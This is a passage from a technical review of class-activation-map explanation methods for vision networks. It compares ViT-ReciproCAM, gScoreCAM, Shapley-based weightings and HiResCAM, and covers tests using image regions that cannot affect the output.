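A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each by a token, a list of several hundred numbers. An extra class token gathers information from the patches, and the classifier uses it to make the prediction. In this setting, a "position" is a patch token, and a "channel" is one entry of the list, taken across all the patches. These correspond only loosely to positions and channels in a convolutional network. Eshghi and colleagues point out that convolution has locality built in, whereas attention, the operation by which tokens exchange information, connects distant patches. After many layers, a patch token may hold a lot of information from other parts of the image.

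In *ViT-ReciproCAM*, Byun and Lee (2023) apply their method at the start of the last transformer block. Each run keeps the class token and one patch token and sets the other tokens to zero. A 224 by 224 pixel image with 16 by 16 pixel patches has 196 patches, so the method runs the end of the network 196 times. A second version keeps a 3 by 3 neighbourhood of patches and gives the middle one the highest weight. They compare both versions with Relevance, a method that uses gradients to trace contributions back through the attention layers.

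| Method | ADCC, DeiT-Base (higher is better) | ADCC, DeiT-Small (higher is better) | Milliseconds per image, DeiT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 64.53 | 64.54 | 132.2 |
| ViT-ReciproCAM, single patch | 59.03 | 58.58 | 86.4 |
| ViT-ReciproCAM, 3 by 3 patches | 69.11 | 70.34 | 88.1 |

The method does worse than Relevance with single patches and better with the larger neighbourhood. Enlarging the neighbourhood in the same way changed ADCC by less than 0.2 points on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. A single token seems to give the transformer too little information, although a cell in ResNet-50's 7 by 7 grid also covers four times the area of a 16 by 16 patch.

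The class token makes the heat map harder to interpret because, by the last block, it has already collected information from the whole image. Every masked run therefore includes evidence from patches that the mask was meant to hide. When Byun and Lee set the class token to zero too, the ADCC of the single-patch version rose by 8.0 points on DeiT-Base but fell by 10.6 on DeiT-Small and 3.2 on DeiT-Tiny. They conclude that keeping the token makes the method more stable across networks. Even when the token is set to zero, some information gets past the mask through the skip connection, which adds a block's unmodified input to its output. The heat map therefore mostly shows what the last block still takes from each patch, and little of what earlier blocks had already used.

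### CLIP

OpenAI's CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. It outputs the similarity between an image and any text prompt, such as "racket", instead of a class score. Chen and colleagues wanted to find the objects that CLIP responds to, but Score-CAM, the most accurate existing method, was very slow. Their version, gScoreCAM, takes one backward pass, averages the gradient over each feature map, and uses Score-CAM's masking to weight only the 300 channels with the highest averages.

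They drew a box around the bright region of each heat map and checked how often it matched the correct box. The datasets were ImageNet-v2, where most pictures have one central object; COCO, where pictures have several; and PartImageNet, where the target is a part such as a bird's wing.

| Method | Forward passes | Seconds per image | ImageNet-v2 | COCO | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0.21 | 38.90 | 11.59 | 10.91 |
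| Group-CAM | 96 | 1.99 | 50.85 | 13.06 | 6.16 |
| gScoreCAM | 301 | 7.40 | 56.61 | 20.83 | 16.34 |
| Score-CAM | 3,073 | 55.75 | 57.78 | 20.43 | 15.76 |
| RISE | 8,001 | 166.57 | 41.39 | 7.26 | 8.69 |

(Localisation accuracy in per cent on CLIP's RN50x16 network; higher is better.)

gScoreCAM matches Score-CAM at about an eighth of the time. Group-CAM, which merges feature maps into a small number of masks, is faster but much less accurate, and on a smaller CLIP network its accuracy on COCO fell to 1.29 per cent.

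In a control experiment with 300 channels picked at random, accuracy was 55.12 per cent on ImageNet-v2 and 18.55 per cent on COCO. Score-CAM's feature maps are evidently so redundant that it can do without nine-tenths of them, no matter which. Using gradients to choose the channels adds about 1.5 and 2.3 points, respectively. It also brings back an old weakness, because a channel whose gradient has vanished will not be among the 300, even if the output depends on it.

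These figures measure localisation, and on ImageNet-v2 they are less impressive than they seem. Chen and colleagues mention that a fixed blob in the middle of the picture scores 52.5 per cent there without using the image or the network.

They also applied gScoreCAM to a CLIP transformer, which has 50 tokens of 768 numbers each. They dropped the class token and arranged the other 49 in a grid, which gives 768 feature maps of 7 by 7. They had to use the second-to-last block, because in the last block only the class token affects the output and the gradients of the patch tokens are therefore zero. Accuracy on COCO was 12.73 per cent, about the same as for a method designed for transformers (12.82) but far below gScoreCAM's accuracy on the convolutional network (20.83). Chen and colleagues list poor generalisation to transformers as a limitation.

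## Comparing the weights with Shapley values

Ablation-CAM weights a feature map by how far the class score drops when only that map is missing. This drop can differ from the map's real contribution, because the other feature maps may make up for the loss or may be useless without it. To see how much this matters, Jung and Oh compared the weights of several CAM methods with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result fairly among the people who produced it.

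### Averaging over every order

Suppose several players earn a payoff together. If they join one at a time, each player can be credited with how much the payoff rises when they join. This credit depends on the order, since an early player may do work that a later one could have done just as well. A player's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders.

Here the players are the $K$ feature maps, and the payoff $v(S)$ is the class score when the maps in the set $S$ keep their values and all the others are zero. The Shapley value of feature map $k$ is

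$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{K!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_k^{\pi} \cup \{k\}\big) - v\big(P_k^{\pi}\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi$ runs through all $K!$ orders and $P_k^{\pi}$ is the set of maps that come before $k$ in the order $\pi$.

In every order, the rises add up to the full score minus the score with no feature maps, so the Shapley values also add up to this difference. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) list three other properties in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Two players who make the same difference to every set get the same credit, and a player who never makes a difference gets none. If the payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each player's credit is the sum of its credits for those two payoffs. The Shapley values are the only way to divide the total that has all four properties.

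Ablation-CAM measures how much a feature map raises the class score when it is added after all the others. With 512 feature maps, a given map comes last in only one of every 512 possible orders.

### Maps that replace each other and maps that need each other

In this example, a network has two feature maps, and its class score is 1 with both maps and 0 with neither. The table gives the values for the first and second map.

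| | Either map is enough | Both maps are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rise when the first map joins first | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Rise when the second map joins first | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley value (average) | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Ablation-CAM weight | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two maps can replace each other, Ablation-CAM gives both a weight of 0, as with the two clues in the earlier picture. If both maps are needed, their weights add up to 2, twice the score being explained.

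The zeros harm a heat map more than the double counting does. If a third feature map adds 1 to the score whatever the other two do, the Shapley values are ½, ½ and 1 in both cases. When the first two maps raise the score only together, Ablation-CAM's drops are 1, 1 and 1, so the pair gets twice the weight it should relative to the third map. When either of the two is enough, the drops are 0, 0 and 1, and the pair disappears from the heat map.

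Poly-CAM's combined weight adds the drop in confidence from hiding a map's region to the confidence gained by showing that region alone. It gets both two-map cases right, because with two maps it is twice the Shapley value. With more maps, it includes only the orders in which a map is added first or last. Suppose confidence is 1 when the regions of at least two of three maps are visible, and 0 otherwise. Showing one region alone gives a confidence of 0, and hiding one region leaves it at 1, so all three maps get a combined weight of zero, although each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

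### What is left of the claim about saturation

Desai and Ramaswamy proposed removal as a remedy for saturated gradients. Three years earlier, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) had shown in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that perturbation can fail in the same way. Their example is a small network that computes the capped sum $\min(a+b,1)$. At $a = b = 1$, the gradients are zero, and removing either input alone doesn't change the output.

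Removal does better when one input alone is not enough to reach the cap. With $a = b = 0.8$, the gradients are still zero, but removing one input lowers the output by 0.2. Each input's Shapley value is 0.5, so the weight is positive but too small. The weights can fall to zero when the evidence is spread over more feature maps. If ten maps contribute 0.2 each to a sum that is capped at 1, removing one leaves 1.8, which is still above the cap. All ten weights are therefore zero, while each Shapley value is 0.1.

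Ablation-CAM is therefore immune to saturation only when a single feature map causes it. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 512 feature maps, so several could plausibly cause saturation together. How often this distorts the weights has to be measured.

### SHAP-CAM and LIFT-CAM

Jung and Oh's SHAP-CAM samples several random orders of the feature maps, because 512 maps have too many possible orders to go through. For each sampled order, it starts with all feature maps at zero, restores them one by one and records how much the class score rises each time. Each map's average rise across the orders becomes its channel weight. One order takes about as many runs of the head as Ablation-CAM, which is 512 for VGG-16, so 100 orders take about 51,000.

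LIFT-CAM estimates the same weights in a single backward pass. It uses DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al.), which compares each activation with a reference value, here its value when all the feature maps are zero. At each nonlinearity, DeepLIFT replaces the gradient with the ratio of the change in output to the change in input, $\Delta y / \Delta x$. This is the "effective slope" that Ablation-CAM started from, applied to one unit at a time inside the head. The resulting contributions add up to the change in the class score, and LIFT-CAM sums them over each feature map to get that map's weight.

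DeepLIFT handles the capped sum correctly. The output equals $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$. When $a$ and $b$ both go from 0 to 1, the input to the ReLU changes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio of the output change to the input change is therefore ½, and each feature map gets ½.

It can fail when both inputs are needed. For $\min(a, b)$ with $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, the Shapley values are 1 and 1, and removal gives 2 and 2. As Shrikumar and colleagues point out, DeepLIFT's simpler "Rescale" rule assigns all the importance to the smaller input, which gives 0 and 2. To handle such cases, they devised a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. Jung and Oh use Rescale because it is easier to implement.

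### How close the weights come

Jung and Oh used SHAP-CAM with 10,000 orders to approximate the exact Shapley values. They compared other methods' weights with these values by cosine similarity, using VGG-16 and 500 random images from each dataset. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of weights are in the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Weights | ImageNet | PASCAL VOC | COCO |
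|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 0.918 | 0.924 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 0.888 | 0.908 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 0.404 | 0.441 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.406 | 0.327 | 0.350 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.385 | 0.329 | 0.412 |
| Score-CAM | 0.195 | 0.181 | 0.157 |

Ablation-CAM comes so close to the Shapley weights that feature maps that replace or depend on each other evidently do not dominate in this head. But these high similarities still allow sizeable differences. At a cosine similarity of 0.972, even the best rescaling leaves a discrepancy 23 per cent as large as the Shapley weights, and at 0.888 it is 46 per cent. Jung and Oh attribute Ablation-CAM's gap to its weights not adding up to the class score. That can't be the whole reason, because cosine similarity ignores any factor common to all the weights. The individual weights must be out of proportion to the Shapley weights, as in the examples with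 three maps.

The low figures for the gradient methods are misleading because a Shapley value is a feature map's total contribution, while Grad-CAM's weight is a rate per unit of activation. For example, a linear head might give every feature map the same weight, and an image might make a fifth of the maps equally active and leave the rest at zero. Grad-CAM's weights are then all equal, but the Shapley values are zero for four maps out of five. The cosine similarity is $\sqrt{1/5} = 0.447$, even though Grad-CAM's heat map divides the class score correctly among the positions.

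A fair comparison would first multiply each gradient weight by the sum of its feature map's values. XGrad-CAM would then probably come close to Ablation-CAM, since Fu and colleagues found that these products predict quite well how much the class score drops when a feature map is removed.

### Do better weights give better scores?

Jung and Oh's comparison of heat maps on VGG-16 also included Score-CAM and their own two methods.

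| Measure | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Ablation-CAM | LIFT-CAM | SHAP-CAM, 100 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop, ImageNet (lower is better) | 31.89 | 29.91 | 29.41 | 29.15 | 27.48 |
| Average Drop, PASCAL VOC | 30.73 | 17.49 | 25.49 | 17.15 | 16.71 |
| Increase in Confidence, ImageNet (higher is better) | 24.0 | 22.8 | 24.1 | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| Increase in Confidence, PASCAL VOC | 32.7 | 29.4 | 34.4 | 38.7 | 43.6 |
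| Insertion, ImageNet (higher is better) | 0.4427 | 0.4345 | 0.4685 | 0.4712 | – |
| Deletion, ImageNet (lower is better) | 0.0891 | 0.1002 | 0.0873 | 0.0866 | – |

Score-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM in Average Drop, on ImageNet with VGG-16, is 2.0 points in this comparison, down from the 16.3 reported by Wang and colleagues. Score-CAM does worse than Grad-CAM in Increase in Confidence, insertion and deletion, but keeps a large lead in Average Drop on PASCAL VOC. The two groups masked the images differently, and the various versions of Score-CAM's weights may also account for some of the change.

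SHAP-CAM improves with more orders. On PASCAL VOC, its Average Drop falls from 22.93 with one order to 17.53 with ten and 16.71 with a hundred. On ImageNet, it falls by less than a point, from 28.16 to 27.54 and 27.48. Jung and Oh conclude that weights closer to the Shapley values find the object's distinctive region more effectively.

Closer agreement with Shapley values seems to improve Average Drop within SHAP-CAM, but this does not hold across methods. On PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM have Average Drops of 17.20 and 17.49, almost as good as LIFT-CAM's 17.15, although their weights have cosine similarities of only 0.329 and 0.181 to the Shapley values. Ablation-CAM's weights have a similarity of 0.888, but its Average Drop is much worse, at 25.49. Average Drop therefore does not depend mainly on agreement with Shapley values.

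Even a single random order beats Ablation-CAM in Average Drop on ImageNet and PASCAL VOC and ties with it on COCO, with practically the same number of runs. But Ablation-CAM does better on PASCAL VOC and COCO when the heat map hides the important region instead of keeping it. Jung and Oh call the resulting loss of confidence Average Drop in Deletion, for which higher is better. Ablation-CAM scores 19.42 on PASCAL VOC and 26.75 on COCO, compared with 17.35 and 24.07 for a single order.

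LIFT-CAM, the practical result of this work, scores slightly better than Ablation-CAM on nearly every measure and needs one backward pass instead of 512 runs of the head. It also beat Grad-CAM on a network that answers questions about pictures, with an Average Drop of 14.14 against 16.71.

### Credit for channels and credit for places

Even exact Shapley weights would not guarantee a correct heat map, because they divide the class score among channels, while a heat map should divide it among locations. Multiplying a channel's weight by its feature map spreads that weight over every cell where the map is active, including cells that don't affect the class score.

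Suppose a network's only feature map has two cells, left and right, each with the value 3. A fully connected head adds the left value to the class score and ignores the right one. The map's Shapley value is 3, which is correct, but the heat map is equally bright in both cells even though only the left one contributes to the score.

LIFT-CAM computes the missing information but then discards it. DeepLIFT gives each cell of each feature map its own contribution, here 3 for the left and 0 for the right. LIFT-CAM sums these to get 3 and multiplies the feature map by that total, which makes the two cells equal again. Summing the contributions across channels at each position, instead of across positions in each channel, would have kept each contribution at its own position.

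A linear head removes the problem of ignored cells. Jung and Oh prove that LIFT-CAM's weights are then the exact Shapley values, which are also the drops that Ablation-CAM measures. For a positive class score, SHAP-CAM, LIFT-CAM and Ablation-CAM therefore all draw the same map, but activation strength counts twice in it. Grad-CAM does not have this distortion, although its weights looked poor by cosine similarity.

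### Treating positions as the players

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead treat each grid cell, across all channels, as a player. Their method is *Shap-CAM*, whose name differs from SHAP-CAM only in capitalization. It replaces the values of an absent cell with the average of the feature map, and the payoff is the confidence in the class. It then enlarges the Shapley values to the size of the image and uses them directly as the heat map, without a weighted sum of feature maps.

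Recipro-CAM keeps one position and hides the rest, so it measures what that position adds when it comes first. Zheng and colleagues instead average what each position adds over random orders, with 10,000 samples by default. If each sample is a full order of a 14 by 14 grid, this takes about two million runs of the head per image.

The gains are small for so much computation. On VGG-16 and ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues report an Average Drop of 28.0 per cent, compared with 31.5 for Score-CAM, and 40.45 per cent of the heat map inside the object's bounding box, compared with 40.10. The comparison is also inexact. The ImageNet Average Drop figures for the other methods exactly match those of Wang and colleagues, although both papers describe choosing 2,000 images at random. Zheng and colleagues probably copied these figures, which would mean that their method was tested on different images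 from the others.

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, also treats positions as players but replaces sampling with a formula. If the output $U$ is approximately linear in the feature maps, a position adds the same amount in every order, and its Shapley value is

$$\phi_n \approx \sum_k \frac{\partial U}{\partial A_n^k}\, A_n^k$$

This is the map of an existing gradient method, HiResCAM. Grad-CAM replaces each gradient in the formula with the average over its feature map. Cai presents this as a theoretical foundation for both methods, but the result depends entirely on the assumption of linearity. Under that assumption, there is no saturation and no feature map can substitute for another or depend on another for its effect, so every reasonable way of dividing the credit gives the same result.

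Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, takes curvature into account. It replaces the gradient $\nabla U$ with

$$\nabla U - \tfrac{1}{2} H A$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives, and $A$ contains all the activations. For a quadratic function, this is the gradient at half the current activations, a sensible compromise between the full feature maps and none. ShapleyCAM then averages over each feature map, as Grad-CAM does. It needs only one extra backward pass.

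However, the class score of a head made of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. For the capped sum with $a = b = 1$, the gradient and the Hessian are both zero, so ShapleyCAM gives 0, while the Shapley value is ½. In such networks the correction can come only from the softmax, which has an effect because Cai applies the method to the class score plus the logarithm of the confidence.

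Cai tested twelve networks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Compared with Grad-CAM, ShapleyCAM raises the combined score ADCC from 78.64 to 78.77 on ResNet-50 and from 78.14 to 78.25 on VGG-16. Changing the output being explained has a larger effect. On ResNet-18, switching from the class score to Cai's sum lowers the Average Drop from 30.2 to 18.7 per cent, while ADCC falls from 77.8 to 77.2.

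The only large gain is on Swin, a family of vision transformers, at a layer inside the last block. On Swin-B, ADCC rises from 27.44 to 48.44, but random channel weights score 48.24. Cai left Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM out of the tests because of their running time, so the results do not show whether the formula can replace removal.

### Objections to Shapley values

All these comparisons treat the Shapley value as correct, which critics dispute. Kumar and colleagues show that the credit depends on how many players share the same information. In the example where either of two feature maps is enough, each gets 1/2. Suppose the network also has a copy of the second map, so that any one of the three is enough. Each now gets 1/3, so the pattern that the second map and its copy detect gets 2/3 of the credit instead of 1/2, even though the picture and the class score are the same. This could matter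 in practice, since Chen and colleagues found that Score-CAM didn't need nine-tenths of CLIP's feature maps.

One proposed remedy, asymmetric Shapley values, counts only the orders in which a cause comes before its effect, so a fully redundant effect gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues reply that the result then depends heavily on what the user already knows about the causes. The remedy would not help much with feature maps anyway, because a layer computes them all in parallel and none of them causes another.

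A separate criticism of Shapley values comes from logic. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, where minimal means that removing any value would break the guarantee. It shows that exact Shapley values can be zero for relevant features and nonzero for irrelevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can even outrank relevant ones, for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

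A small case shows how this happens. Let the output be 1 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is 1, and explain the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$. The value of $x_1$ guarantees the output by itself, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. Let unknown features be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and take the expected output as the payoff. It is ¾ when nothing is known, ½ when only $x_2$ is known, and 1 whenever $x_1$ is known. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is therefore

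$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{3}{4}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = -\tfrac{1}{8}$$

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) blames such results on averaging over sets of features that should not count. One can defend −⅛ as the correct answer to a different question, since learning that $x_2 = 0$ does make an output of 1 less likely when $x_1$ is unknown. The example also depends on the baseline. If absent features are set to zero, as in SHAP-CAM, $x_2$ is already at its baseline and its Shapley value is zero. Such proofs show that Shapley values can differ from logical relevance, but not how often they do in an image classifier.

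The baseline is a more pressing problem for SHAP-CAM. Kumar and colleagues warn that removing features independently produces inputs unlike any in the training data, and that the model's behaviour on those inputs affects the explanation. They describe a demonstration in which models discriminated illegally on ordinary cases but behaved differently on artificial ones, so KernelSHAP, a common method for estimating Shapley values, made them look fair. Filling in plausible values for the missing features would avoid such inputs, but an exact calculation would need a separate distribution for every set of features, and there are $2^{512}$ sets of 512 feature maps.

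Ablation-CAM is less exposed to this problem because each of its runs sets only one of VGG-16's 512 feature maps to zero, while SHAP-CAM's runs set about half of them to zero on average.

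## Tests in which part of the image cannot affect the output

CAM-type methods apply each channel's weight everywhere its feature map is active, including places that the head ignores. Several researchers have measured this error on networks in which part of the image cannot affect the output. Any brightness in that part of the heat map is an error, and researchers can detect it without masking images or relying on human opinion about what the network should use.

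### One weight for a whole feature map

Suppose a photograph shows one dog above another, and the head uses only the upper cell of each feature map. One feature map responds to dogs' faces and has the value 4 in its upper cell and 6 in its lower cell. Another responds to paws, which are visible only on the lower dog, and has the values 0 and 5. The score for "dog" is the sum of the two upper cells, 4 + 0 = 4.

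Removing the face map lowers the score from 4 to 0, so its Ablation-CAM weight is 1. Removing the paw map changes nothing, so its weight is 0. The heat map is therefore a copy of the face map. The upper dog caused the entire drop, but the lower dog, which the head ignores, looks more important in the heat map.

| Position | Used by the head | Face map | Paw map | Ablation-CAM | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
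|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | yes | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Bottom | no | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 0 |

Grad-CAM makes a larger error. For both feature maps, the gradient is 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom, so both get a weight of 0.5. The paw map gets this weight even though it is inactive at the top, the only area the head uses, and it brightens only the bottom of the heatmap. Ablation-CAM avoids this mistake because removing a feature map that is inactive in the area the head uses does not lower the score.

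Score-CAM fails much as Ablation-CAM does. In a real picture, the face map is close to zero in the background, and the mask made from it leaves both dogs visible. The network responds to the upper dog, and the resulting weight brightens both dogs in the heatmap.

These methods give each feature map one weight for all positions. A position the model does not use therefore stays dark in the heatmap only if the weighted activations there sum to zero or less, and the methods do not ensure this.

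*SVD-Fusion CAM* describes the same problem in terms of matrices. Put the gradients in a table $G$ with a row for each of the $N$ positions and a column for each channel. Grad-CAM replaces this table with

$$W = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top} G$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so every row of $W$ is the same. The paper proves that $W$ is never a better approximation to $G$ than the best table of the form $uv^{\top}$, in which the entries of $u$ can differ from one position to another. The two are equally good only if the dominant pattern in the gradients is flat across the image. Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM don't use gradients, but their weights also amount to a table with identical rows.

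### HiResCAM and Layer-CAM

The obvious remedy is a separate weight for every position of every feature map. HiResCAM, which Cai linked to Shapley values, works this way. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, simply leave out Grad-CAM's averaging step, so that each activation keeps its own gradient as its weight. They prove that this is exact for a network that ends in one fully connected layer. The class score is then

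$$S_c = b_c + \sum_n \sum_k w_n^k A_n^k$$

with a weight $w_n^k$ for each position and channel. The gradient equals this weight, so before the ReLU each cell of the HiResCAM map is precisely that position's contribution to the score. With several fully connected layers the proof no longer applies. But a position with no connection to the output always has a gradient of zero, however many layers the head has, so HiResCAM always leaves it dark.

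Layer-CAM also uses a separate gradient for each position, but it sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying them by the activations. If two feature maps contribute 3 and −2 at the same position, HiResCAM gives it 1 and Layer-CAM gives it 3. Both methods assign zero to positions the output doesn't use, but Layer-CAM overstates the total contribution at positions where some feature maps contribute negatively.

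A removal method could also set one value of one feature map to zero at a time. For VGG-16, with 512 feature maps of 14 by 14, that would take 100,352 runs of the head instead of 512.

To see how much the averaging matters, Draelos and Carin trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, with one fully connected layer in place of average pooling, on PASCAL VOC 2012. They measured the distance between each Grad-CAM map and the exact contributions. On the ResNet variant, the average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, so Grad-CAM departs from the exact contributions for all twenty classes. The experiment does not test Grad-CAM against HiResCAM, whose distance is zero by definition.

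People looking at the maps would not have noticed this. In 250 side-by-side comparisons, crowd workers found Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, rounder and more focused on the labelled object for most classes. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines (31.8 per cent against 29.1 on the ResNet variant). Applying one weight to the whole feature map tends to fill in the rest of the object, which looks like an improvement and raises localisation scores.

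This could do harm in medicine. Draelos and Carin compared HiResCAM and Grad-CAM on AxialNet, a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. For two lung findings, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM's maps suggested that the network had relied on the heart and the body wall.

### A network that cannot use the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov and colleagues ran the most direct test of Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM. They trained a network much like VGG-16 on ImageNet but left out the last pooling step, so its final feature maps have 14 by 14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, they fixed all weights for the lowest nine rows of cells at zero, so the rest of the network receives only the top five rows.

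Cells in these five rows still depend on pixels further down, so the part that cannot affect the output is less than nine fourteenths of the image. It is the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows, or 24 per cent of the area. The network's top-1 accuracy was 66.5 per cent, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same design without the fixed zeros. The drop was probably so small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject near the middle.

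They then made two datasets of 100 images each, with one image per animal class. For STACK-MIX they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class, which leaves a visible seam. For STACK-GEN they used an image generator to make pictures of one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind, and cropped them so that one animal was mostly inside the unusable strip.

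For each heat map $\Lambda$ of the predicted class, enlarged to the size of the image, they computed

$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{strip}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. The right answer is zero. A map with the same value everywhere would score

$$\sqrt{\frac{54 \times 224}{224 \times 224}} = \sqrt{\frac{54}{224}} \approx 0.49$$

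The measure is not the strip's share of the total brightness, and a figure such as 0.21 is hard to picture. It becomes clearer when converted into the typical (root-mean-square) brightness of the strip relative to the rest of the image, which is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\mu^2}{1-\mu^2}\cdot\frac{170}{54}}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to the average scores on STACK-MIX.

| Method | STACK-MIX, $\mu \times 100$ | STACK-GEN, $\mu \times 100$ | Strip's brightness relative to the rest |
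|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 | 36% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 | 38% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 | 41% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 | 43% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 | 53% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 | 61% |
| Uniform map | 49.1 | 49.1 | 100% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 | 107% |

(Lower is better.)

Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM thus make the strip more than a third as bright as the rest of the picture, although nothing in it can change the output. They do slightly better than Grad-CAM, but with 100 images and standard deviations around 10, each average is uncertain by about a point, so the order of the three could be due to chance. In theory, Ablation-CAM has the advantage of ignoring feature maps active only in the unused area, but this makes little difference here. That is plausible because both parts of each picture in these datasets show the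 same kind of animal, so most relevant feature maps will be active in both.

The figures probably understate the problem. The head ignores nine of the fourteen rows of cells, but the strip covers only the lowest three and a half rows. Brightness in the other ignored rows is not counted as an error, because pixels there can still affect the output through cells higher up.

Opti-CAM does worst of the methods that depend on the class. Brightening the strip cannot lower the masked image's score, so Opti-CAM's search does not penalize a bright strip. Average Drop does not penalize it either, because this network's confidence is the same whether the strip is bright or black. Eigen-CAM, which ignores the head, does no better than a uniform map.

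Taimeskhanov and colleagues also studied Grad-CAM on a small, untrained network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and a single linear layer that ignores the lower half of the feature maps. All other weights are random. They proved that if the convolutional layer has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image is not completely black, including the lower half.

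Random channel weights are negative as often as positive, so at an ignored position the weighted sum of the feature maps falls below zero about half the time. The ReLU sets those negative values to zero and keeps the positive ones, so the average is positive. The proof confirms that nothing in Grad-CAM's formula prevents ignored positions from receiving positive scores, but it establishes little about trained networks, whose weights are not random. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau name the focus on initialisation as the main limitation of their theory in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*.

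### Feature positions are not pixels

HiResCAM gets a perfect score, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that its maps are black over the lowest 136 rows of pixels, or 61 per cent of the image. Only the lowest 54 of those rows cannot affect the output. The other 82, more than a third of the image, can change the class score, but HiResCAM never highlights them.

Both boundaries follow from the network's design. Each cell of the final feature maps covers 16 rows of pixels in the enlarged heat map, so the five rows of cells that the head uses cover the top 80 pixel rows. Interpolation makes the fifth row of cells fade out over the next 8 pixel rows, and everything below row 88 is black.

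But a cell depends on much more of the image than the 16 by 16 patch it covers in the heat map. Thirteen convolutions with 3 by 3 filters and four rounds of pooling make each final value depend on a square 196 pixels wide, called its receptive field. The fifth row of cells is centred at about pixel 72, so its receptive fields reach 98 pixels further down, to about pixel 170, where the unusable strip begins.

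HiResCAM correctly identifies which cells the head uses. The software then enlarges the grid, and a reader mistakenly takes a bright cell to mean that the pixels under it mattered. The decisive detail may lie up to 98 pixels away. Draelos and Carin call the enlargement acceptable because convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. The networks do preserve the order of the cells, so a higher cell responds to a higher part of the picture, but each cell can also depend on pixels outside the area it covers.

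All methods that enlarge the grid of a late feature map, including Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM and Recipro-CAM, have this problem. It is worse in deeper networks. In ResNet-50, the receptive field of a cell in the final grid is wider than the 224-pixel image, so almost any pixel can influence almost any cell.

Moving to an earlier layer shrinks both the cells and the receptive fields, and *SVD-Fusion CAM* offers a rule for when this is worthwhile. It argues that combining layers of different resolution should help when the target covers fewer than about four cells, or 2 per cent of the image on a 14 by 14 grid, because a heat map cannot resolve anything finer than one cell. In its experiments, combining layers raised the share of maps whose brightest point fell on the target by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest. Among the eight existing methods it tested,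 HiResCAM performed best.

Another limit of the unusable-strip test is that it penalises false brightness but not false darkness, so a map with a single bright pixel in the top corner would get a perfect score of zero.

### Four images in a grid

Rao and colleagues used a different construction, which tests for confusion between two objects of the same class. They started from an existing test, the Grid Pointing Game (GridPG), which joins four images of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid. The network processes the whole grid, and the method has to explain one of the four classes. With $A^+(p)$ for the positive brightness at pixel $p$, the score for image $i$ is

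$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{image } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{grid}} A^+(p)}$$

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. The test used only images that the network classified with at least 99 per cent confidence, so that each would contain strong evidence for its own class.

A low GridPG score doesn't prove that a heat map is wrong. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, fur in one picture may actually raise the score for the other breed, and a faithful map should then highlight both. Rao and colleagues therefore designed a version called DiFull ("fully disconnected"), in which each image passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own head, so the class score for the top-left image cannot depend on the other three. They put another image of the same class in the bottom-right corner, where it looks relevant but has no influence on that score.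 A method that highlights these two images equally and nothing else would score 0.5.

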